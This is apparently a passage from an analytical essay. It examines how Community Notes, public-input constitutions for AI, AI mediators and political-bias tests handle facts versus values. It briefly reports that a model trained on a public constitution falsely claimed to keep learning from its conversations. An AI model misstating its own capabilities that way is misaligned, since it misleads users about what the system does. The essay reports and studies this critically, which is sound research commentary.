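Agreement between opponents is evidence of accuracy because one of them usually has a reason to object. Suppose, using invented figures, that each camp accepts 90 per cent of true claims that suit it and 60 per cent of false ones, but only 50 per cent of true claims that hurt it and 10 per cent of false ones. If the camps judge independently, both will accept 45 per cent of the true claims that suit one camp and hurt the other, and 6 per cent of the false ones.

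In this example, the camp that benefits from a claim endorses 90 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, so its endorsement is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true. Both camps endorse 45 per cent of true claims and 6 per cent of false ones, which raises the ratio to 7.5. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the camp that would have preferred the claim to be false. But requiring both camps to agree would also reject 55 per cent of true claims.

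Agreement is much weaker evidence when both camps like the claim. Each camp then accepts 90 per cent of the true claims and 60 per cent of the false ones, so a true claim is only 2.25 times as likely as a false one to be endorsed by both. If both camps got the claim from the same mistaken source, their agreement is even weaker evidence. A shared error like the Oregon panel's about casino revenue would pass a test based on agreement between opposed groups.

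Bridging seems to increase trust. In the surveys of Twitter users, Republicans rated the notes it selected about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes selected by the old 84 per cent rule, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) compared notes with experts' simple warning flags on misleading posts that suited the reader's own party. Replacing the flag with a note made Trump supporters 4.5 percentage points more likely to see such a post as misleading, and Biden supporters 2.4 points more likely. Only the notes gave reasons, though, so the explanation may have mattered more than who wrote it.

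de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, a submission to the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, argue that the features that make notes credible also make them slow and ineffective on polarising topics. That is a fair description of the problem, but a missing note isn't a verdict that the post is true. X could make this clearer by telling readers when raters have failed to agree on a proposed note. At present readers see nothing, and may reasonably assume that nobody objected.

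### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began accepting notes from AI systems, and the number of notes published each day has since risen by 86 per cent. X's own team built the most prolific of these systems, using versions of its Grok model. Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those published. Human volunteers still rate every note that the public sees.

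The team also uses AI to predict what those volunteers will approve. A model called ClaimOpinion scores each draft on how likely raters are to find that it addresses the post's claims without adding an opinion. X trained it on past ratings and the raters' reasons for them. Anyone who wants to run an AI writer must first submit 50 notes, and enough of them must score well. In effect, X screens new AI writers using earlier raters' judgments of what counts as opinion.

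X's system then filters drafts further. One model predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful, and another compares it with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. After submission, other software monitors the ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers a great deal of time. The system's notes used only 22 per cent of all ratings.

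But the filters also apply the bridging test before most raters have seen the note. If volunteers have rejected accurate corrections about elections in the past, the software will learn to predict rejection and may hold back the next one. X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit according to its success rate, which is the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A rate of 20 per cent allows 500 notes a day, and 10 per cent allows 50. An AI writer that specialised in elections, with average results, would fall well short of 10 per cent, while one that exposed cryptocurrency scams could submit far more.

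Some of the checks do concern evidence. For posts with pictures or video, one model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources, and rejects a note if the two don't match as the note claims. This could catch errors that raters in both camps would miss. But the team reports its success in ratings, speed and views, so its figures don't show whether AI-written notes are more or less accurate than human ones.

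Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, found that her AI writer also had trouble getting reliable facts. It often couldn't read state and local government websites because they block automated visitors, so it had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. A system without official fact-checkers can still depend on professionals for its facts.

She also objects that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate note writing, while its owner spreads election conspiracy theories. The team replies that its system has no special access and that anyone can inspect the code. That is a better safeguard than most companies offer, but X now drafts half of the published corrections on its own platform.

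### Meta's version

Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. After a year and a half, it had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Meta also said that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. That figure shows that some notes reach a large audience, but not how many false posts go without one.

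*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3 per cent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Volunteers may have been correcting other posts, so the figure doesn't measure the programme's total output, but it suggests that notes are a poor substitute for that site's work. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a later review of Meta's notes on the midterm elections, found that volunteers behaved differently from professionals. A note only has to be helpful to people on both sides, so it can pass without containing a fact check.

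The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined Meta's plan to introduce notes in other countries. The Board's *Community Notes* says the programme assumes that "consensus signals can reliably approximate accuracy", and warns that this may fail where organised groups control many accounts. The Board also worries about countries where people are divided along more than one line. For example, if the software learns to look for agreement between two parties that both belong to the ethnic majority, supporters of both may endorse a false rumour about a minority. The software would treat this as agreement between opponents and show the rumour as a correction.

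In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and its Oversight Board urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Fact-checkers have biases, but they can publish a correction that one camp hates and contradict a mistake that both camps share.

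## Public input on the rules of AI models

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to gather rules for an AI model from about a thousand Americans. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, later had people around the world rank a chatbot's answers. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a small research group, looked for the values behind people's opinions. All three projects asked the public about values but left factual questions, such as what a model can do, to the organisers. The organisers' answers to those questions sometimes determined which values could count.

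### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. Researchers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. A model compares possible answers to a question and chooses the one that fits a principle better, and researchers use these choices to train the model to prefer such answers. Anthropic had put together Claude's constitution itself, partly from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) considered public input into models' behaviour crucial.

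*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations produced an alternative. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Trial runs without this screen had attracted a lot of spam. The organisers assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. This argument is weak because many people who have heard of something haven't talked about it in the past month.

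Participants voted on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers started the discussion with 21 statements of their own to show what a suitable statement looked like. Seven of these were based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

Huang and colleagues think the organisers' seed statements are unlikely to have mattered much, because 275 statements remained after moderation. But at least nine of the 21 seed statements appear almost word for word in the final list of 75 principles, some merged with participants' statements. The organisers' wording therefore contributed to about an eighth of the public's constitution. This probably did little harm, since participants would have asked unprompted for an AI that isn't "threatening or aggressive".

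### Ordained ministers and police informers

The organisers removed about three quarters of the statements. They had decided in advance to reject duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, irrelevant statements and anything too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they rewrote statements instead of deleting them. They left in political arguments, including a statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, which failed for lack of support.

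The most questionable removals were of statements the organisers called irrelevant, meaning that a constitution could not bring about what the statement asked for. The organisers did not apply this test consistently.

| Statement or principle | What happened to it | Could a constitution bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI should report illegal activity" | Removed as irrelevant | No, the model could only write text |
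| "The AI should be up to date with all current events" | Removed as irrelevant | No, it would need new training data |
| "AI should be an ordained minister" | Failed for lack of support | No |
| "AI should have emotion" | Failed for lack of support | No, only the appearance of emotion |
| Show "learning from mistakes and improvement" | Adopted | No, only the appearance of learning |

Whether an AI should report crimes is a value judgment, and many people would probably oppose it. The organisers dropped statements on the subject because the chatbot they were training couldn't report crimes. They were right about that fact, but dropping the statements left the project without a usable vote on the value judgment. The question is now a practical one, because AI agents can send emails and fill in online forms. The organisers could have kept such statements in the vote and published the results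 in a separate list of things the model couldn't yet do.

Huang and colleagues admit that moderation "involved a certain amount of judgment" and list the subjective decisions they made at each stage. They also released the data and code, and Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) shows the two constitutions side by side. This openness is a good answer to a charge of secret manipulation, but it doesn't give participants any say over how their input was filtered.

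### How votes became training principles

The organisers chose among the 275 statements using Polis's measure of agreement across opinion groups. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the chosen statements was 0.723. Polis had found two groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85 per cent agreement in each to reach that score.

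*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. But an 85 per cent requirement is much stricter than majority rule. Its main fault is that it leaves out whatever people disagree about. The organisers had marked eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy. None of the eight appears recognisably in the constitution, although a participant's statement about conspiracy theories partly overlaps with one of them. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed, so the constitution gives no guidance on that choice.

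Next, three people merged similar statements, and the team turned each result into an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The team tried to change as little as possible, but merging can change what a rule covers. One participant wanted information that reflects "both sides of the political spectrum". After merging, this became "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". The new wording covers far more than politics, and a model could apply it to a question with only one well-supported answer. Other principles require the model to stick to the facts. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and say that such choices need much more human input.

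### What the public's constitution changed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Their overall abilities were nearly the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |

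The difference in harmlessness was barely significant. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

The clearest difference was in social bias. In one test, researchers ask the model questions that don't contain enough information to answer and see whether it falls back on stereotypes. The model with the public constitution relied on stereotypes less in all nine categories. Its advantage was relatively large for disability, which the public had mentioned but Anthropic's constitution had not. On political questions, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to answer more often.

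The public had asked for facts over opinion, and the public constitution also affected what the model treated as fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution replied that it had no view on "controversial claims", while the model with the public constitution answered no and gave the evidence.

The principle about learning from mistakes had the opposite effect. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model with the public constitution answered "Absolutely!" and said it kept getting smarter. The other model correctly replied that it didn't learn from its conversations. Participants had described what they wanted an AI to be like, and training on their description led the model to make a false claim about itself. The organisers' feasibility test should have caught this principle.

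Two of the researchers wrote questions to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how common such answers were. The team also didn't measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a long document written mainly by its own staff. The Collective Intelligence Project later helped set up the 2025 industry forum on AI agents.

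### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English.

OpenAI chose requests to a chatbot for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, and each participant saw between 5 and 20 of them. Participants ranked four answers to each request and explained their choices, but didn't comment on the Spec itself. Separately, a model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and on average participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

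OpenAI acknowledges that the 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. The company had also trained that model on human preference data, so some of its judgements may have matched participants' because of that training rather than the Spec's wording.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The last topic involves both facts and values. Researchers can test whether a crystal cures migraine, but it is a value judgment whether a chatbot should bring up the evidence with someone who only asked which crystal to buy.

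OpenAI looked for ways to reduce the largest disagreements. In one method, a model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to those of participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals. Changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules were the least likely to pass.

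### Changes that OpenAI refused

OpenAI accepted clearer wording on political content written for a broad audience, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). The company did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences.

OpenAI had reasons for both refusals. Participants had considered each request on its own, so they had no occasion to think about the effects of someone generating millions of tailored political messages. They also had not weighed erotica against the safety of children or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A rule against tailored political messages fits OpenAI's promise in a later version of the Spec, *Model Spec* (2025), not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation".

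The danger of mass manipulation is real, but how large it is and how well a company could prevent it are factual questions. OpenAI answered them internally, partly by considering risks that it said were not visible in the survey data. As with Meta's glasses, outsiders can't easily check a judgment that depends on what the company knows about its own products. But OpenAI made this judgment after participants had stated their preferences, so readers can see what they wanted and what the company refused, whereas Anthropic's project had no results to publish for rejected statements.

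LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that OpenAI made the final decision. The company doesn't dispute this and says it never showed participants its final proposals for approval. It also concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy. It could have addressed the first problem fairly easily by sending participants the proposed wording and its reasons for rejecting the other changes.

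### Too subjective to keep

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published the participants' criteria for a good answer. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each request from −10 to 10 and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). The researchers then used language models to remove unusable criteria, which left around 15,000 for 986 requests.

Some of the removed criteria were useless remarks like "I like this". Others were irrelevant, unclear or contradictory, and some were "excessively subjective", meaning hard to apply. That last reason is odd in a study of people's values, because a criterion such as "be wise" may be too vague for scoring answers but still shows what somebody cared about.

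Hitzig and colleagues concede that the language models' quirks could have affected which criteria were removed. In their defense, they say that people reviewed the work and that they released a full version of the data alongside a short one with up to four criteria per request. But they made the full version after the first round of removals, so readers can't use it to check the effect of that round.

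The scoring also favours criteria that many people rated, because it weights each one by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. Only the author of a new criterion rated it, while several participants rated each ready-made one. A ready-made criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. This gives extra weight to wording the participants didn't write, though it makes sense to trust a rating more when it comes from many people.

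The criteria predict what people prefer, though not very precisely. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

### Where OpenAI draws the line

In earlier versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI had to decide when a chatbot should present several viewpoints and when it should just answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, recommended that the model separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of presenting "both sides". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, OpenAI told the model in the February 2025 version to focus on "factual accuracy and reliability" and to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources without taking an editorial stance. Applying this rule still requires someone to decide which sources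 are reliable.

One of OpenAI's examples from that version is the question "Do Black lives matter?" The recommended answer is an unequivocal yes, followed by an explanation that the phrase is also a civil rights slogan and the name of a group. The yes is a value judgment that no measurement could establish, but OpenAI treats it as settled. That seems right, since balance would be absurd here. The example also separates the moral claim from the movement, so a person can accept the claim and still disagree with the movement's policies. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. It can't avoid this entirely, because it has to choose which moral questions to treat as settled.

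Hitzig and colleagues give harder examples and name the section of the Spec that covers each one. The section where OpenAI places a question suggests what kind of question OpenAI thinks it is.

| Request to the chatbot | Section of the Spec | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Would a universal basic income help the US economy? | "Seek the truth together" | Mixed: evidence, plus a view on which effects count as help |
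| What are the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal? | "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" | Factual, but it asks for only one side |
| How can a manager legally avoid hiring women? | "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" | Factual, about the law, but with a discriminatory aim |
| How should a parent explain "our beliefs on being gay" to a child? | "Be empathetic" | Mostly a matter of values |

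On basic income, one criterion was that the chatbot should stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way. That is a sensible rule for economic claims, and better than requiring balance regardless of the evidence. The short version omits this rule. It says that the chatbot should provide data from trials and thorough pros and cons, discuss incentives to work, and avoid implying that poorer people are lazy.

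The criteria for the parent's question are harder to reconcile. One requires the chatbot to keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, while another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are "as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones". The researchers had tried to select compatible criteria, but these are compatible only if the affirmation doesn't count as an opinion. One can defend treating that view as settled, as OpenAI does with the value of Black lives, but the parent may have been asking for help with the opposite belief.

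The scoring of this example is also doubtful. One of OpenAI's models got full marks for the affirmation, although its answer doesn't contain one. The answer includes advice to treat everyone kindly and a blank for the family's belief. A parent who disapproved of same-sex relationships could have filled in the blank and used the rest unchanged.

### The Spec in late 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A false premise is relatively easy to handle because the model can correct it. But if a user asks why a new diet prevents dementia and there are only two small studies, the model has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner described this choice, which depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be.

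The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model following this rule would not falsely claim to learn from every conversation.

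According to the same article, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work. People can influence a conversation as users, but a sample of the public has no formal power over the rules.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. This matters for separating facts from values because most of the difficulty lies in claims that mix the two, and an example about whether the Earth is flat would not help a model with the question about basic income.

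### Values instead of opinions

The Meaning Alignment Institute tried to identify people's values without asking them for rules. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) presents the method, which the institute tested on 500 Americans with funding from OpenAI. The test used three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted advice.

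A participant first said how ChatGPT should respond. Another chatbot then asked why, and what the participant would pay attention to when making such a choice. It tried to get past slogans, policy positions and rules that people followed only because others expected them to. It then drafted a "values card" from the conversation, with a short description of the value and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could correct and approve the card.

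Suppose one participant begins with "abortion is murder" and another with "her body, her choice". The first might end up with a card about helping the girl examine her religious duties, and the second with one about helping her decide without pressure. The slogans contradict each other, but a chatbot could give advice that respects both cards.

Other participants then compared pairs of cards. They read a short story, written by a language model, about a person who had moved from one value to the other, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If enough of them agreed, the institute recorded a link consisting of the situation, the original value and the wiser one. These links form a "moral graph". The highest-ranked values are those that people see as improvements on others, which need not be the most popular.

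The method's weakness is how it defines a value. Someone who says that abortion is always wrong may be stating a considered moral conviction whose most important feature is that it forbids something. A card about what the girl should attend to leaves the decision to her, which is close to the other side's view. Before the conversation began, the institute decided what kind of statement counts as a value, and that choice can favour one side of a moral dispute even if the chatbot is polite to both.

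Setting aside policy positions can also hide factual disagreements. Two people may share a value but recommend opposite things because one of them is wrong about the medical risks of abortion, and the moral graph wouldn't show this. The stories also give the language model some influence, since a well-told story can make almost any change of mind look like progress.

The institute replies that participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and came away understanding better what mattered to them. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. Their approval is better evidence than participants' opinions on whether a briefing was balanced, because people are the best judges of their own values. But they gave it right after talking to a helpful chatbot that had worded their views attractively. A stricter test would show people their original answer and their card a week later and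 ask which one they would want an AI to follow.

Members of the institute have since proposed extending the approach from AI models to institutions such as markets and governments. In the 2024 paper they warned that models aligned only with their operators' intentions would follow instructions even to wage war or make addictive products. OpenAI now describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its approach, but harm minimisation and its other values limit what a user can ask for.

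## AI mediators and assistants that supply facts

An AI mediator is a language model that drafts statements intended to express a group's common position, much as the Meaning Alignment Institute's chatbot put one person's values into words. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of an AI mediator, which was built at Google DeepMind. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The machine gets no briefing document, so its facts come mostly from what the participants write.

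### From private opinions to a group statement

The participants, usually five, never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, and a second uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the statements that do best.

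The participants then rank these statements themselves and write private critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements and selects among them in the same way. Participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one. They preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time.

In all, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part, most through an online crowdsourcing site. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly picked one member from each of 75 six-person groups, trained them as a mediator and offered them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

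The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. The gap grew by about 8 points on average, but didn't change in a comparison group whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. However, the gap grows by the same amount whether members come to agree on something true or something false.

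### A fair compromise on a false figure

An invented example shows how a mistake can get through. Five residents are discussing whether their council should close the library. Four believe the library costs £2 million a year. The fifth has read the accounts and knows it costs £200,000. The machine drafts three statements and predicts these rankings.

| Candidate statement | Two who want to close it | Two who are reluctant | One who has read the accounts |
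|---|---|---|---|
| Close the library, which costs £2 million a year | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| Replace it with a mobile service, because £2 million a year is too much | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Keep it open, because it costs only £200,000 a year | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The mobile service wins because three of the five residents prefer it to closing the library and four prefer it to keeping the library open. It is a fair compromise between the five opinions, but the two reluctant residents might have wanted to keep the library if they had known what it cost.

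The fifth resident can object in the critique, but the others don't see it, so they learn the correct figure only if the machine puts it in the revised statement and that version survives the next vote. The machine handles the correction like any other minority opinion. In the experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average and got a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements. Giving minorities extra weight is a good way to handle one resident valuing libraries more than the others do, but not a disagreement about a figure from the accounts. If all five residents had believed the £2 million figure, nobody would have objected.

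Tessler and colleagues write that the machine can't check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They add that other democratic processes have the same weakness, and recommend using the machine as part of a larger process. Outside raters found its statements clearer, more informative and more logical than those of the human mediators, but statements with these qualities can still be false.

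The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023, in which a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population met for three one-hour sessions. They left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony, but opinion still moved. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent.

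The researchers tested whether groups moved towards the side that the machine's statements favoured and found no clear relationship, which is some reassurance about slant. But the test depends on a statement taking a side, so it would probably not have flagged the library compromise, which is in the middle of the group's opinions.

### An expert on tap

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that their original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information. They suggest adding an AI "expert on tap" that participants can question. It could answer from a set of balanced documents that people have vetted in advance, or search the web.

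They also suggest letting participants add notes to each other's factual claims, as volunteers and AI systems do on X. A vote like the Habermas Machine's would decide which notes everyone sees. This would help when somebody has a good source and the others are open to it. But in the library example, the four mistaken residents could still vote the correction down.

Tessler and colleagues also warn that an assistant meant to improve accuracy could end up "cooking the books" by silencing minority views. An assistant should correct a wrong figure for the library's cost, but if it also corrects a resident who calls the library a waste of money, it takes a side on a question of value.

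Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper on using AI to help large numbers of people deliberate, are more cautious about AI that writes consensus statements for a group. They accept AI that finds agreement among positions people have already stated, but think that AI which generates the statements may replace the deliberation it was meant to support. They also describe experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. If so, organisers can't learn much from participants' ratings about whether an assistant is neutral.

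Their safeguards include making the assistance optional, offering several drafts and having people approve whatever the AI writes. These work better for opinions than for facts, because a resident can tell whether a draft expresses her view of libraries but can't confirm a cost she doesn't know.

Sometimes a participant already knows the missing fact. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of three chose between candidates after each member had received some of the information about them. Some groups had a language model that facilitated the whole discussion, some had one that worked with individuals, and some had none. The groups with a whole-discussion facilitator were best at bringing out the strengths of the best candidate. In half of them, at least two members ended up with all the information they needed to identify the right choice. A facilitator like this might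 have got the fifth resident to mention the accounts. But the researchers had written the information, so the groups never had to decide which of two conflicting figures to believe.

### When people choose the documents

California's official voter guide, which ran to 144 pages in 2024, has impartial analyses of each ballot measure and arguments from both campaigns. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions using only the guide, and tested it on 1,463 California voters before that year's election. They assigned each voter one of three measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half the voters could use the chatbot, and the other half got the guide on a web page.

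The chatbot users did 18 per cent better on questions that required reading further into the guide, but no better on basic ones. They were also about half as likely to be very confident of a wrong answer. A week later, when nobody could look anything up, the two groups did equally well. The chatbot had no clear effect on how people voted. The chatbot seems to have helped people search the guide but not learn more of what was in it.

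This design leaves the choice of facts to people whom voters can identify, in this case state officials, but it also carries over any mistakes they make. Like the quizzes on Oregon's citizen statements, the researchers' quiz couldn't reveal what the guide had left out. The printed guide also shows which pages the campaigns wrote, which a chatbot can obscure. If it repeats a landlords' group's prediction about rents without naming the group, the voter may mistake the prediction for the state's analysis.

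A Stanford team built a similar assistant on data from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan encyclopaedia of American elections. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used the assistant rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, and they chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who used whatever source they liked. The second finding is more useful because users' ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

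### When the model chooses its sources

Most voters who consult AI use an ordinary chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the 2026 midterms may have been the first American elections in which meaningful numbers of people did this, treating chatbots as non-partisan researchers. States United's *AI and Elections* warns that registration deadlines and postal voting rules differ between states and even counties, so an answer based on the wrong state's or year's rules can make somebody lose their vote.

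| | Vetted documents | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sources | Officials or organisers, in advance | The model, for each question |
| What participants have in common | The same documents | Perhaps nothing, if they word their questions differently |
| Most likely failure | The documents leave something out | The source is wrong, old or about another place |
| How a critic can check | Read the documents | Ask many questions and compare the answers |

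Web search can find a court ruling from yesterday or an argument that an advisory group overlooked. If a briefing on immigration gives only one estimate of the undocumented population, a participant can ask for others. But web search also makes complaints of bias much harder to settle, because there is no fixed text to examine.

*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a paper on urban planning, recommends first giving everyone the same curated material, then giving them an AI that helps each person question it. Its main reason is that people can't ask about things they have never heard of, but a briefing can include them. This is the better arrangement for a deliberative poll. Organisers could add web search for questions the briefing doesn't answer, as long as they publish the answers and sources.

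Even an assistant limited to vetted documents selects which passages to use and what to stress, so any slant in the model matters with or without that limit.

### How the companies test for slant

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote the five questions on each topic from perspectives ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to answer without good reason.

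In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all traffic, including requests for recipes and computer code, so it is a poor guide to how often answers about political subjects such as immigration are biased.

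The five faults in OpenAI's test do not include factual errors. One-sided coverage counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so whoever writes the grading rules has to decide which questions those are. Even a mildly worded question can contain a disputed claim. One that OpenAI labelled "conservative neutral" asks about the costs of "an open US border with Mexico", and many people would deny that the border was open. The test also excluded web search, so it did not assess how the model chooses sources.

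*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' approach to health care and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 and 94 for Anthropic's own two models, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

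Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's even-handedness, which could bias the results, so it compared Claude's verdicts with GPT-5's. The two agreed 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest disagreement was over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A bigger problem with the comparison between models is that Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no such instructions.

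### A harsher test

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, also used pairs but looked more closely at the wording. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that "his speech was received well" but "included several controversial claims" leaves a different impression when the order is reversed. This kind of framing can't be detected from a single answer. They asked models to praise and to criticise matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had GPT-5.5 check the answers for 38 techniques of slanting a text.

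| Company | Anthropic's test, equal help | Phan and colleagues, equal tone and framing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 40.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 25.2% (Grok 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 38.0% (GPT-5.5) |

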